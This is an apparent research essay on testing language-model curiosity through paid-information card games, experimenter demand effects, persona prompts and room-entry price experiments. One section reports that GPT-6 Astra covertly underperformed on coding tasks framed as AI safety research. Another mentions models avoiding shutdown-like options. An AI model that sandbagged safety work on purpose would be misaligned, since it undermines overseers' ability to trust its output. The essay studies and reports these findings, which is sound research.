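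GPT-4o may be weaker evidence against the point-saving explanation than it appears. Its switching point for oversight fell from 7.34 to 3.82, and *Beyond Mimicry* concludes that the model became much more sensitive to oversight when oversight should have mattered least. But the slope also became shallower, so GPT-4o's choices depended less on the amount of oversight. According to the fitted curves, its probability of picking 3 with no oversight also fell, from about 98 to 80 per cent. Part of the change may therefore be a general reluctance to pick 3 in the final round.

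Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 less often when the prompt said the game was ending, the reverse of what the point-saving explanation predicts. Perhaps the word "final" made shutdown or deletion sound more serious. This model's published final-round figures for oversight and reduced computing power are identical, which looks like a copying error, so its oversight result is doubtful.

A more basic problem is that the original prompt described a single choice in a fresh conversation and never mentioned rounds. A model could easily have assumed that nothing would follow. If so, the added sentence about the final round gave it no new information. *Beyond Mimicry* treats the stability of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the clearest evidence that its preferences aren't strategic, but we would see the same stability if Gemini had treated the original game as a one-off. A better comparison would tell the model that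 five rounds remain in one condition and that none remain in the other, as the Horizon Task does.

The test also doesn't measure curiosity, because none of the options gave the model any information. Even a perfect result would show only whether the model avoids things like shutdown for the sake of points. The experiment is useful here mainly because a card test could easily repeat its problems. If an experimenter adds "the game is over" to the offer, runs fewer trials and finds that the payment rate is no longer significantly above zero, that doesn't show that the model was paying for future use.

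### Removing every later use

The simplest control is to offer the information only after the last choice. For example, the model could guess the colour of the same face-down card several times, earning 10 points per correct guess and seeing no results until the end. Looking at the card is worth 5 points for each remaining guess, so 30 points with six guesses left, 5 points with one left, and nothing after the last. A model that only maximises points should pay 2 points to look in the first two cases and decline in the third.

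The weakness of this control is that the model has only the experimenter's word that no more guesses will follow. Playing several complete games in one conversation would show the model that each game ends as promised, much as participants in the Melbourne experiments learned over many trials. But it would also give the model a reason to look for patterns in the cards and make the experiment's purpose easier to guess.

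The experimenter could instead end the session as soon as the model has seen the card. But a language model doesn't see anything until someone runs it on the text. If the program closes the conversation before running the model on the message that reveals the colour, the model never sees what it paid for, and a curious model that understood this would decline. The experimenter therefore has to run the model once more, which gives it another reply in which it could use the colour, if only to mention it to the user. The experimenter can promise to discard that reply, but the model can't check that promise either.

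Nor does the end of a conversation guarantee that the information is gone. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, separates three things that people often confuse:

- the number of steps in a task
- the amount of text a model can take in at once
- whether the system keeps information from one session to the next.

The size of a system's context window and its ability to keep information beyond that window can vary independently. A system can have a very large window and no lasting memory. One with a small window may get through a long task by writing summaries for itself. The experimenter should therefore switch off any stored memory, remove access to files and notes, and make sure that no other program passes a summary to a later session.

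These steps make the information useless, but the model will act on what it believes. A model used to having a memory may assume that it still has one. If the experimenter tells it that it doesn't, the control depends on the model accepting another unusual statement about its situation. The model might also consider whether a developer will use the conversation as training data, although it is hard to see how knowing the colour of one card would help it then.

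Comprehension checks in separate copies of the conversation can reveal some of these misunderstandings. The experimenter can ask what the score is, how many guesses remain, and whether anything from the conversation will be available later. Asking these questions in the original conversation, just before the offer, would draw the model's attention to the purpose of the test.

A model that answers correctly can work out that the card is useless, but it may not use this fact when it decides whether to buy. The search agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* called nearly all of their results useless and mostly kept searching. Discarding every model that fails the check could also bias the sample, because the models that remain may be the ones best at giving experimenters the answers they want. Experimenters can also check a model's behaviour on the offers in which the card is useful. A model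 that buys the card for 2 points with six guesses left, but refuses to pay 40 points for it, can weigh the colour's usefulness against the price.

### Reducing the usefulness gradually

An experimenter can make the card less and less useful instead of relying on a single offer of useless information. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* describes a design that does this with people. School A is worth 30 to a student, and School B is worth either 40 or 10, with equal odds. A student who doesn't know B's value should choose A. A student who learns it can switch to B when B is worth 40, gaining 10 half the time.

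The information helps only if the student has a choice. If School A has a place with probability $p$, the information is worth $5p$ on average. Each of the 180 participants faced several values of $p$, including zero, and chose the cost at which they would stop buying the information. The case $p = 0$ tested curiosity, because the student would go to School B regardless.

In the card test, the prompt could state the chance of a bonus round in which knowing the colour is worth 40 points. The experimenter would find the highest price the model accepts at several chances above zero, draw a line through the results and extend it to zero. This avoids having to tell the model that the card is useless. If $h$ is the value of any unstated use that the model suspects, and $k$ is what seeing the card is worth to it for its own sake, the highest acceptable price is

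$$c_{\max}=40p+h+k.$$

At $p=0$ the experimenter is left with $h+k$, and can't tell the two apart. Suppose one model thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of some other use, also worth 40 points, while another is certain that there is none but values seeing the card at 2 points:

| Stated chance of a bonus round | Highest price for a model that wants only points and suspects nothing | Highest price for a model that suspects another use | Highest price for a curious model |
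|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| 25% | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 10% | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The suspicious model and the curious model would behave identically at every level. Extending the line also assumes that it is straight. People often give small chances too much weight, and if a model does this too, the amount it pays may stay fairly high at a 5 per cent chance and then drop suddenly at zero. The extended line would not show this drop, so it would wrongly suggest that the model is curious.

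Errors create a similar problem because they can only raise the average when the right payment is zero. A participant in the school experiment who should pay nothing can pay too much by mistake but can't pay less than zero. The blank card gives a rough measure of this error. If a model pays an average of about 1 point for a blank card, paying the same for a useless colour isn't evidence of curiosity.

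Making the offer at zero is still useful because the result can be compared with the line. If the line predicts a price of 2 points and the model pays nothing, the zero may have had an effect of its own. It might have prompted the model to decline, or the model might treat "impossible" differently from "very unlikely".

### Saying that the card is useless

All of these controls depend to some extent on telling the model about its situation, and the model can react to what it is told in at least three ways. It can believe the statement and stop expecting to use the colour. It can disbelieve the statement, perhaps because people seldom try to sell something they have just called worthless. Or it can take the statement as a hint about how to behave.

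A model can mostly believe the announcement and still have reason to pay. If the announcement lowers the probability the model assigns to an 80-point bonus round from 30 to 10 per cent, paying 2 points still makes sense, because the threshold is 5 per cent. Continued payment is therefore weak evidence that the model wants the information for its own sake.

A fall in payment is ambiguous too, because an obedient model might take the announcement as advice not to buy. Another model might take it as a sign that the experimenter is testing curiosity, and pay more. The two reactions could cancel out across many conversations, so that the announcement appears to have no effect.

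The Horizon Task largely avoids this problem. Participants know how many choices remain, so they can work out for themselves whether new information will help. In Nussenbaum and Daw's version, one monkey on the screen conveys as much as a paragraph of explanation. A card test could include a line such as "guesses remaining" in every prompt and change only the number. Alternatively, every prompt could state the probability of a bonus round in the same sentence, with zero as one of the values.

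This makes the useless offer less conspicuous, but it requires the model to draw the right conclusion from a number, which GPT-3 didn't do in the Horizon Task. An experimenter may therefore want to use both kinds of prompt. If the model pays about as often with a plain counter as with an explicit statement, the wording of the statement probably isn't why it pays.

### Why a habit survives these controls

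Suppose a model passes every check. It buys the card when the colour is useful, buys it less often as the colour becomes less useful, and correctly says that the colour can't matter after the last guess. If it still pays 2 points for the card after that guess, a learned habit of looking is a good explanation, and calculation is a poor one unless the model doubts what the experimenter has told it.

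The habit doesn't require the model to expect a benefit now. It could be a response to features of the situation, such as a hidden object and an offer to reveal it. Ending the game, clearing the memory or lowering the chance of a bonus round reduces or removes the expected benefit that a calculating model would base its choice on, but leaves those features in place.

A language model's strategy for gathering information can carry over to situations that differ from its training. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes models that learned to play slot-machine games, either by copying expert play or through rewards. The models applied what they learned to other kinds of slot-machine game and to games six times as long. This doesn't show that they would gather information when it is useless.

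A habit might even explain why payment falls. If looking was more useful in long training tasks than in short ones, a model could learn to look more whenever many steps remain. Its payment rate would then fall with the number of guesses, even if it never calculated what the colour is worth. To detect this, an experimenter could keep the number of guesses high but make them all about a different card. A model that tracks usefulness should stop buying, while one that responds only to the length of the game should continue.

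## Does payment follow what the experimenter seems to want?

If a model buys the card to please the experimenter, it should buy less often when the experimenter seems to want it to decline. One extra sentence in the prompt is enough to change what the experimenter seems to want. But a resulting change in the payment rate is hard to interpret, because a model trained to follow instructions may obey the extra sentence even if it had been buying the card for some other reason.

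### Cues in both directions

Most researchers try to stop participants from guessing what a study is about. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) instead told some participants that they expected or wanted a high result, told others that they expected or wanted a low one, and measured the difference between the two groups' responses.

The aim was to find the "natural" action, meaning what a person would do with no thought of pleasing the researcher. Nobody can observe it directly, since even ordinary instructions may hint at the hypothesis. But if one cue pushes behaviour above the natural level and another pushes it below, the natural level must lie between the two results.

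De Quidt and colleagues used weak and strong cues. A weak cue states an expectation. In an investment game, for instance, the researchers told participants that they expected people shown those instructions to invest more (or less) than they normally would. Both versions are honest, because the researchers do expect the cue to have some effect. A strong cue asks for help and begins "You will do us a favor if you".

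They tried these cues in eleven standard tasks, with about 19,000 people online. The gap between the upward and downward weak cues averaged 0.13 standard deviations. It ranged from almost nothing when people worked without performance pay to 0.29 when they decided how much to return to a player who had trusted them. The gap between the strong cues averaged 0.6 and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. In a yes-or-no choice that splits people about evenly, one standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so the average gaps would be about 6 or 7 points for weak cues and 30 for strong ones.

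### A range for the card

An earlier version of the paper, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), explains that the method also works for yes-or-no choices, where the quantity of interest is the share of people who say yes. In the card example, this share is the payment rate. The figures below are invented.

| Offer | Cue to decline | No cue | Cue to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, mild cue | 45% | 60% | 75% |
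| Card, cue that the model obeys | 5% | 60% | 98% |
| Blank card, mild cue | 5% | 10% | 20% |

With the mild cue, the model's natural payment rate, meaning the rate without any influence from what the experimenter seems to want, lies between 45 and 75 per cent. The wording of the original offer may have encouraged the model to pay, but this can explain at most 15 points of the 60 per cent payment rate. The remaining 45 points could reflect curiosity, but they could also reflect a habit of looking or an expectation that the colour will be useful.

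The cue that the model obeys gives a range from 5 to 98 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. The drop to 5 per cent doesn't show that the model had been paying to please the experimenter all along. Someone absorbed in a novel will put it down when their host asks, even if they weren't reading it to please the host.

The method is more useful for comparing the card with the blank card. If $r$ is the natural payment rate, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the rates with cues to pay and to decline, then

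$$r^-_{\text{card}}-r^+_{\text{blank}}\;\le\; r_{\text{card}}-r_{\text{blank}}\;\le\; r^+_{\text{card}}-r^-_{\text{blank}}.$$

With the mild cues, the model's natural payment rate is between 25 and 70 points higher for the card than for the blank. The lower figure compares the rate for the card when the model has a reason not to buy it with the rate for the blank when the model has a reason to buy it. This allows for a good subject that recognizes the blank card as a check.

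De Quidt and colleagues did this with a task in which people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Using the weak cues, they estimated that paying people a cent per 100 points increased effort by 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations. With the strong cues, the range was 0.23 to 1.21. Both ranges excluded zero, so a wish to please the experimenter couldn't explain all of the effect of pay.

The experimenter also has to allow for chance. With 200 conversations for each cue, a payment rate of 45 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. If the sample is small, a narrow range of payment rates across cues may therefore be less informative than it looks.

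### What the range assumes

A cue has to push behaviour in the intended direction. To check this, de Quidt and colleagues had people make the same choice twice, adding a strong cue the second time. About 65 per cent moved with the cue, 30 per cent didn't move and 5 per cent moved against it, which is too few to affect the average much.

This problem could be worse with a single language model, because every conversation uses the same weights. If the model tends to treat cues as traps, as a version of o3 did in a few transcripts from Højmark and colleagues, most of its conversations could shift in the opposite direction from the cue. The experimenter should always include an offer without a cue and check that its payment rate falls between the rates for the two cued offers.

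A cue must also outweigh any hint already in the offer. Let $b$ be the model's belief about what the experimenter wants, where 1 means certainty that the experimenter wants it to pay, −1 means certainty that the experimenter wants it to decline, and 0 means it has no idea. Suppose the offer by itself hints at paying with strength $p_L$, and the experimenter adds a cue to decline with strength $p_T$. Each strength is the probability, in the model's eyes, that the signal is informative rather than noise. By the rules of probability,

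$$b=\frac{p_L-p_T}{1-p_Lp_T}.$$

If $p_L$ is 0.6, the model starts out 80 per cent sure that the experimenter wants it to pay. A cue to decline of strength 0.3 only reduces this to 68 per cent. The model still thinks the experimenter wants it to pay, so its payment rates under both cues may be above the natural rate. A cue of strength 0.8 reduces the figure to 31 per cent, which is enough for the method to work.

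In the card offer, the statement that the colour is useless may be a strong hint. An experimenter can test whether a cue outweighs that hint by asking separate copies of the model which choice the researchers want. Most copies should answer "decline" after the cue to decline.

De Quidt and colleagues asked a similar question of people who had just decided how much of a dollar to share. After the strong cues, 65 per cent of those asked to give more thought the researchers wanted large gifts, compared with 24 per cent of those asked to give less. After the weak cues, the figures were 54 and 23 per cent. The two kinds of cue changed people's beliefs by similar amounts, but the strong ones changed behaviour much more. This suggests that people respond to being asked for a favour as well as to learning what the researcher wants.

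Experimenters sometimes try to remove the hint by saying that there are no right or wrong answers. De Quidt and colleagues argue that this usually won't fully work, because participants weigh the reassurance against whatever else they have noticed. The reassurance would lower a language model's confidence that the study is about curiosity, but a model that started out fairly confident would probably still lean towards paying.

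The method also assumes that the cue changes only what the subject thinks the experimenter wants. A cue to pay could easily violate this assumption in the card test, because the model may reasonably infer from the cue that the colour will matter after all. It would then pay more often because it expects to use the information, and the experimenter would mistake this for a wish to please. Asking separate copies of the model how likely the colour is to matter, with and without the cue, would help to detect this.

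### How far people follow cues

Several large studies suggest that people seldom change their behaviour much to help a researcher. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experimental designs with over 12,000 online respondents. One tested whether people prefer news from outlets that favour their political party. Some respondents received no information about the study's purpose, while others received a hint or the full hypothesis. In some versions, different groups read opposite predictions, each with a plausible reason.

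Without any information, an average of 33 per cent of respondents picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Telling them the hypothesis made them more likely to identify it but no more likely to give answers that confirmed it. Mummolo and Peterson also offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answering as the researchers hoped. The bonus sometimes changed the results, but it had no detectable effect across all the experiments combined.

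*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports similar findings from 2,254 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance and used a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their choices, judgements or attitudes.

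De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this research in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the impact of demand effects is probably limited. They think good design is normally enough to deal with the problem, and recommend measuring a range when doubts remain.

The evidence is less reassuring for a payment rate, even when the subjects are people. Mummolo and Peterson measured whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between two groups. If that knowledge had made everyone in both groups 10 percentage points more likely to agree, the difference would have stayed the same. A payment rate comes from a single group, so a similar shift would change it. This is another reason to compare the card with the blank.

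In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imagined a dishonest researcher who uses strong cues to push two conditions in opposite directions. In one test, students priced lottery tickets for a $10 prize. People usually offer too much for a small chance of winning and too little for a large one. To eliminate this pattern, the researchers asked for lower bids on the ticket with a small chance and higher bids on the ticket with a large chance. Students still offered about $1.74 for a ticket worth $1 on average, and only $6.11 for one worth $9.

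The cues didn't eliminate or reverse any of the effects that the researchers expected to find. However, opposing cues could create a false effect in the larger online samples. Delaying a payment by a week should have made the same difference whether the week started today or tomorrow, but with opposing cues the results could differ.

A card test is more like that last comparison. For a model with no curiosity and no other reason to look, the card and the blank are worth the same, so even a slight wish to please could create a difference between them. It is also easy to run thousands of trials on a language model, and with enough trials a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

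### When a hint becomes an order

Models may well respond more than people do to cues about what the experimenter wants, in part because many people don't take in the cue. Mummolo and Peterson found that sizeable shares of respondents couldn't identify a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. In the 2017 version of their paper, de Quidt and colleagues report that people who correctly identified what the researchers wanted changed their behaviour by about one standard deviation in response to the strong cues, while the others hardly changed theirs. This comparison sorts people by their answers afterwards, so it isn't a clean test, but it suggests that low average responses partly reflect inattention. A language model is much less likely than a person to skim a two-paragraph prompt.

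Models may also respond more to cues because they have less at stake. In the key-pressing task, people who received no performance pay responded more to strong cues than those who did, presumably because changing their effort didn't change their pay. If 2 points don't otherwise affect a model's choice, even a slight tendency to comply could decide it. The human evidence is mixed, because people choosing between hypothetical sums responded about as much as those playing for real money, although the stakes in those games were small.

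The most important difference is that developers train chat models to do what people ask. A person who hears that a researcher hopes for a certain result can decide not to act on it, but a model may treat the same sentence as part of its task. Zhou and Ackerman's models did better work when told to take care, and Hsu and Arnesen's behaved differently when told what a test was meant to measure. These results don't show how models would respond to a mild cue about a card, but they are a reason not to assume that the human average of 0.13 applies.

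Even the weak wording, "we expect you to pay more often than you normally would", may be too strong for a model that makes a single choice. A person deciding how much to invest can invest slightly more than usual, but the model can only pay or decline, so it may respond as if it had been told to pay.

An experimenter could present the wish as background information instead. For example, two colleagues could make opposite predictions about whether the model will pay, and each could run half of the sessions. The prompt would truthfully state whose session it was and what that person had predicted, without asking for anything. The prediction may still influence the model, but the model has more room to ignore it. Training the model on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, keeps the wish out of the prompt entirely, but it changes the model and takes much more work.

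Measuring the strength of a cue in points would also help. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that being certain the researchers wanted high effort motivated people about as much as an extra 0.2 cents per 100 points, a fifth of the one-cent rate. Similarly, if a model buys the card as often at 5 points with a cue to pay as it does at 2 points without one, the cue is worth 3 points. A cue that gets the model to pay 10 points for a blank card is working as an order, and the experimenter needs a milder cue.

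### Hiding the design can change the question

Researchers who don't measure demand effects usually hide the design instead, so that each participant sees one version of the offer and doesn't know about the others. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that hiding the design can bias results when researchers use a language model to simulate people.

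Researchers asked GPT-4o mini to act as a customer and say whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. Each prompt mentioned one price and didn't explain that the researchers had chosen it at random. About 1,000 people answered similar questions, and they bought less as the price rose. The simulated customers bought less at both very low and very high prices than at prices in between.

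This probably happened because the model treated the price as a clue about the rest of the situation. When Gui and Toubia asked it to fill in missing details, a higher price led it to give higher prices for competing products, a higher price for the customer's last purchase and a later expiry date for the product. Changing the price therefore also changed the model's assumptions about the shop. The researchers' question could have meant either what happens when someone sets a price at random or what usually happens in shops where the price is that high.

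Adding the missing details caused another problem. When the researchers specified a competing product's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. That price affected their choices much more than it would affect a real shopper's.

Gui and Toubia propose describing the experiment's design to the model. In their revised prompt, they told it that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know this. Predictions became more accurate for every model they tested, by between 1 and more than 60 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted chance of a purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.397.

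However, the revised prompt also told the model to act as an expert in predicting customers' choices instead of as a customer, and some of the improvement may come from that change. The remedy is also meant for predicting other people's choices, where more information about the study can only help. A model making its own choice could use the same information to work out what the experimenter wants.

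This problem could easily occur in a card test. A model may take a price of 10 points as a sign that a card matters more than one costing 2, and buy it for that reason. Raising the price would then barely reduce how often the model pays, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't care about points. A reasonable compromise is to explain how the price was chosen without explaining the hypothesis. The experimenter could tell the model that a random number generator picked a price between 0 and 10 points and that the price has nothing to do with the card. This makes the offer look more like an experiment, but doesn't reveal whether the experimenter hopes the model will pay.

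### The same task for a different purpose

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) provides direct evidence that a task's stated purpose can affect what a model does. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the researchers built pairs of technically identical coding tasks, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, according to OpenAI's finding as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

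OpenAI linked the gap to Astra's ethical doubts, so the model wasn't necessarily trying to please anyone. But a card test could use the same kind of comparison, keeping the cards, points and price the same while the prompt described a study of curiosity, thrift or arithmetic. If the payment rate changed considerably, the experimenter couldn't treat any single version as a measure of the model's curiosity about the card. The contrast between Astra and Sol is a reason to repeat this check for each new model.

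### Cover stories and hidden measurements

A cover story gives participants a false or incomplete account of a study's purpose. Mummolo and Peterson describe a study of racial attitudes whose participants thought it was about people and places in the news. In a card test, researchers might tell the model that they are studying how well models keep track of a score.

The Astra result shows why a cover story may affect whether a model pays. A model that infers the study is about keeping score may protect its points, while one that infers it is about conversation may look at the card to have something to discuss. Using several cover stories rather than one would show whether the choice of story matters. If the model pays about 50 per cent of the time under all of them, its guess about the purpose probably has little effect.

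A model that realises the story is false may also stop believing other statements in the prompt, including the statement that the colour is useless. De Quidt and colleagues point out that deception can undermine their method too, because participants who are used to second-guessing researchers will ignore the cues. It would be safer to give the model a true but incomplete explanation. The experimenter could also measure how well the model keeps score, and mention only that.

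Making each offer in a fresh conversation also helps to hide the experiment's purpose, but it leaves the model with nothing to compare the price with, as happened with Gui and Toubia's simulated customers, who were misled. Starting each conversation with a few practice games and then making one offer might be a sensible compromise.

In their review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson are optimistic that good design can limit experimenter demand effects, but some of the usual precautions don't work as well with language models. Winichakul and colleagues note that most published economic experiments also rely on anonymous decisions and real payments. It is unclear what anonymity would mean to a language model, or whether points are a real payment. Tests of language models therefore depend more on hiding the hypothesis.

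The most thorough approach is to record whether the model uses a limited budget on useless information during an unrelated task, so that nothing looks like an experiment. For example, an agent could be sorting a company's invoices with a budget of 50 file openings. One file contains the result of an office raffle from years ago and is labeled as such. Opening it uses one of the 50 openings and can't help with the invoices. If the model doesn't suspect a study, it can't be opening the file to please a researcher.

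However, this makes other explanations more likely. A raffle result might conceivably explain an odd payment in the accounts, so a careful agent could open the file just in case. An agent might also open every file it comes across. To test for this, the experimenter would need to include another file of the same size, labelled as empty, and check how often the model opens it. The budget must also be tight enough that opening a useless file means giving up something the model would otherwise use. A card game can rule out usefulness more convincingly, but a model can recognise it as a test much more easily. If the model paid for useless information in both settings, that would be better evidence than a high payment rate in either one.

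### Asking the model what it thought

Experimenters often ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. De Quidt and colleagues did so, but warned that the answers could be biased in the same way as the choices. Participants may pretend not to have guessed the purpose because they want to be good subjects, or claim a guess they never made because they want to seem clever.

A model's decision can also affect its answer. Once the transcript shows that it paid for a useless card, curiosity is an obvious explanation, whether or not the model had thought of it before. To test for this, the experimenter could give every copy of the model the same offer, write a decision to pay into half of the transcripts and a decision to decline into the other half, and then ask each copy what the study was testing. If the copies that appear to have paid mention curiosity more often, the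 model is at least partly explaining the decision after the fact.

Only after the model has chosen should the experimenter ask what it thinks the test was for. The first question should be open, such as "What was this about?", because a list of possible hypotheses would suggest answers. A correct guess doesn't show that the model acted on it, just as people in the online experiments often learned the hypothesis without changing their behaviour.

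Many experiments ask only for a one-word answer, so a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Even a model that writes out its reasoning can leave out things that affect its choice. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. Guessing why someone is selling a useless card is presumably much easier. A model could also pay because the offer resembles experiments in its training text, without forming anything like the thought "this is a test".

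This makes it risky to discard the conversations in which a model says it suspects a test and treat the rest as free of suspicion, because the rest would include those in which the model suspected a test and didn't say so. Cues in opposite directions avoid this problem, because they can change what a model does even when it never says what it believes.

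## Does payment depend on the model's role and on who bears the cost?

If a language model buys the card because it is playing the assistant, it should buy less often when the prompt gives it a different role. Similarly, a hotel receptionist may ask every guest about their journey but lose interest in journeys when the shift ends. If the model buys the card to be helpful, it should stop when a user has to pay, because the colour is no use to the user either.

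No known published study has varied both the model's role and who bears the cost when the information is useless. Two experiments come fairly close to a card test, though. One offers models the answers to word puzzles, and the other charges them to enter rooms full of letters.

### The missing-letter game

In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang and co-authors gave nine models a curiosity questionnaire written for people, followed by three games. Each model rated how well each of the questionnaire's 24 statements described it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

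People averaged 5.03 for enjoying new experiences and knowledge, and no model scored lower. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 7 every time. But every model scored below people for thrill-seeking and for coping with the stress of the unfamiliar. Some models also answered related statements inconsistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.29 and 0.61 on a consistency index where people scored at least 0.80. Salecha and colleagues found that models tend to describe themselves flatteringly when they recognise a personality test, so high scores for an attractive trait are weak evidence of curiosity.

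The missing-letter game is more informative because the model has to make a choice. It tries to complete a nine-letter word with two or four letters missing, in return for a bonus, and then decides whether to see the correct answer. The researchers repeated each of 60 words ten times. *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that models looked at the answer in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 37.8 per cent for people. The human figure comes from published psychology research, so those people weren't given the same prompt.

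The published paper's main text says that looking doesn't affect any reward, but the prompt in its appendix warns the model that it will lose part of its bonus if it looks. So the models faced a penalty for looking, though a vague one. Suppose the bonus is 10 points, looking deducts 3, and the model's estimated chance that its word is right is 20 per cent. If it can lose points only from a bonus it has earned, its expected loss from looking is just 0.6 points.

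The answer may not have been useless either, because the printed prompt doesn't rule out correcting the word after seeing the answer. If the model thinks it can make that correction, looking raises its expected bonus from 2 points to 7.

The wording also makes declining awkward, because the model must choose one of four replies, and the two that decline also say that it knows, or may know, the answer. A model that is sure it doesn't know the answer, and doesn't care, can't decline honestly. An assistant that has learned to check its work and admit uncertainty would often ask for the answer even if it had little interest in the word.

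In the second game, the model is in a submarine and can open one of two windows, one with a less predictable view. Every model chose the unpredictable view less often than people did. This is hard to reconcile with general curiosity, but it fits the assistant role, in which a model checks its answers and avoids anything that sounds risky. In the third game, a ten-round chat with a stranger, the models asked roughly as many questions as people do, but asking questions is also part of an assistant's job.

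### One experiment, two conclusions

The October 2025 version of the paper concluded that language models are generally more curious than humans. The version published in July 2026 concludes that the models' behaviour doesn't reflect an intrinsic trait of curiosity.

The evidence changed much less than the conclusion. Both versions contain the same questionnaire averages and the same prompt for the word game. The main addition is an analysis of how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers the questionnaire in different roles, such as a curious student or a human with no emotions. Its scores changed substantially on all six parts. The researchers argue that a fixed trait wouldn't be so easy to change with a sentence in the prompt.

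This argument is weak because the prompt tells the model what role to play, so the new scores may show only that it follows instructions. A curious actor would also give different answers if a director asked for a character with no emotions.

The effect may not extend to behaviour, either. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which models took on an agreeable or self-controlled persona. The personas were clear from the models' questionnaire answers but mostly undetectable in their risk-taking or their sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If curiosity works the same way, a model playing a curious student might rate itself as highly curious yet buy the card no more often than before.

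There is some evidence that a curious persona can change what a model does. Wang and co-authors told GPT-4o-mini that it was a smart and curious student and encouraged it to ask itself questions. Its accuracy on a test of detective-style reasoning rose from 38.2 to 45.2 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent when they only asked it to think step by step. But the prompt also described the behaviour they wanted, so the persona itself may have contributed little to the gain.

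Neither version of the paper settles whether the models were curious. The obvious next step is to repeat the word game with each persona, at a stated price and with no chance to correct the word.

### A score that appears late

The published version gives another argument against an intrinsic trait. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the model's internal activity. A technique called the logit lens converts the activity at any layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. In Qwen, the curiosity score stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only in the last four. Wang and co-authors take this to mean that curiosity isn't a drive that influences the whole computation.

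However, the score is a number that the model is about to write, and a model may work out most of an answer before its activity looks like any particular digit. The same late rise might appear if Qwen were asked how many days there are in a week, and that would not show that it lacked the knowledge before the last four layers. The researchers would need to compare the curiosity score with answers to ordinary factual questions.

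A different method suggests that preferences can affect a choice much earlier. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks and found a pattern of internal activity that tracked how much the model favoured each task. By strengthening this pattern for one task and weakening it for the other, they could make Gemma-3-27B choose the first task about 99 per cent of the time. Doing the reverse reduced this to about 1 per cent.

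The intervention worked best at layer 23, well before the final layers. Gilg and colleagues used a different model and studied preferences between tasks rather than curiosity. But their result shows why a score that becomes readable only in late layers is poor evidence that nothing influenced the choice in earlier ones.

### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung tested whether Claude models would pay for content they liked. They built a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room covered topics the model had often chosen when asked what it wanted to talk about, including consciousness for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

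Each session began with a tour in which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter. It could then move between rooms, read letters or wait. It automatically replied to each letter it read.

Every model had ten sessions in each of three conditions:

- **Free exploration.** There were no prices or rewards.
- **Entry prices.** After four letters, the model learned that it had 200 coins and that rooms now charged for entry. The favourite topics cost 20 coins, coding and repetitive tasks 10 each, and criticism 2.
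- **Entry rewards.** After four letters, the model learned that entering a room now earned coins. The favourite topics paid 2 coins, coding and repetitive tasks 10 each, and criticism 20.

The table shows the average number of letters that each model read per session in the most and least expensive rooms.

| Model | Condition | Favourite topics | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Free exploration | 4.6 | 2.0 |
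| Claude Opus 4 | Entry prices | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Entry rewards | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Free exploration | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Entry prices | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Entry rewards | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Free exploration | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Entry prices | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Entry rewards | 2.3 | 5.8 |

In all three conditions, Opus 4 read more letters on its favourite topics than on anything else. Sonnet 4 had a stronger preference when exploration was free, but adding prices reduced its favourite topics from 55 to 28 per cent of the letters it read. Sonnet 3.7 had almost no preference to begin with.

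Tagliabue and Dung argue that even 25 per cent is a lot when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest, because demand for most goods would fall much further. But the models paid only to enter a room, and they read their first four letters before the prices began. The argument would be good if they had paid for each letter.

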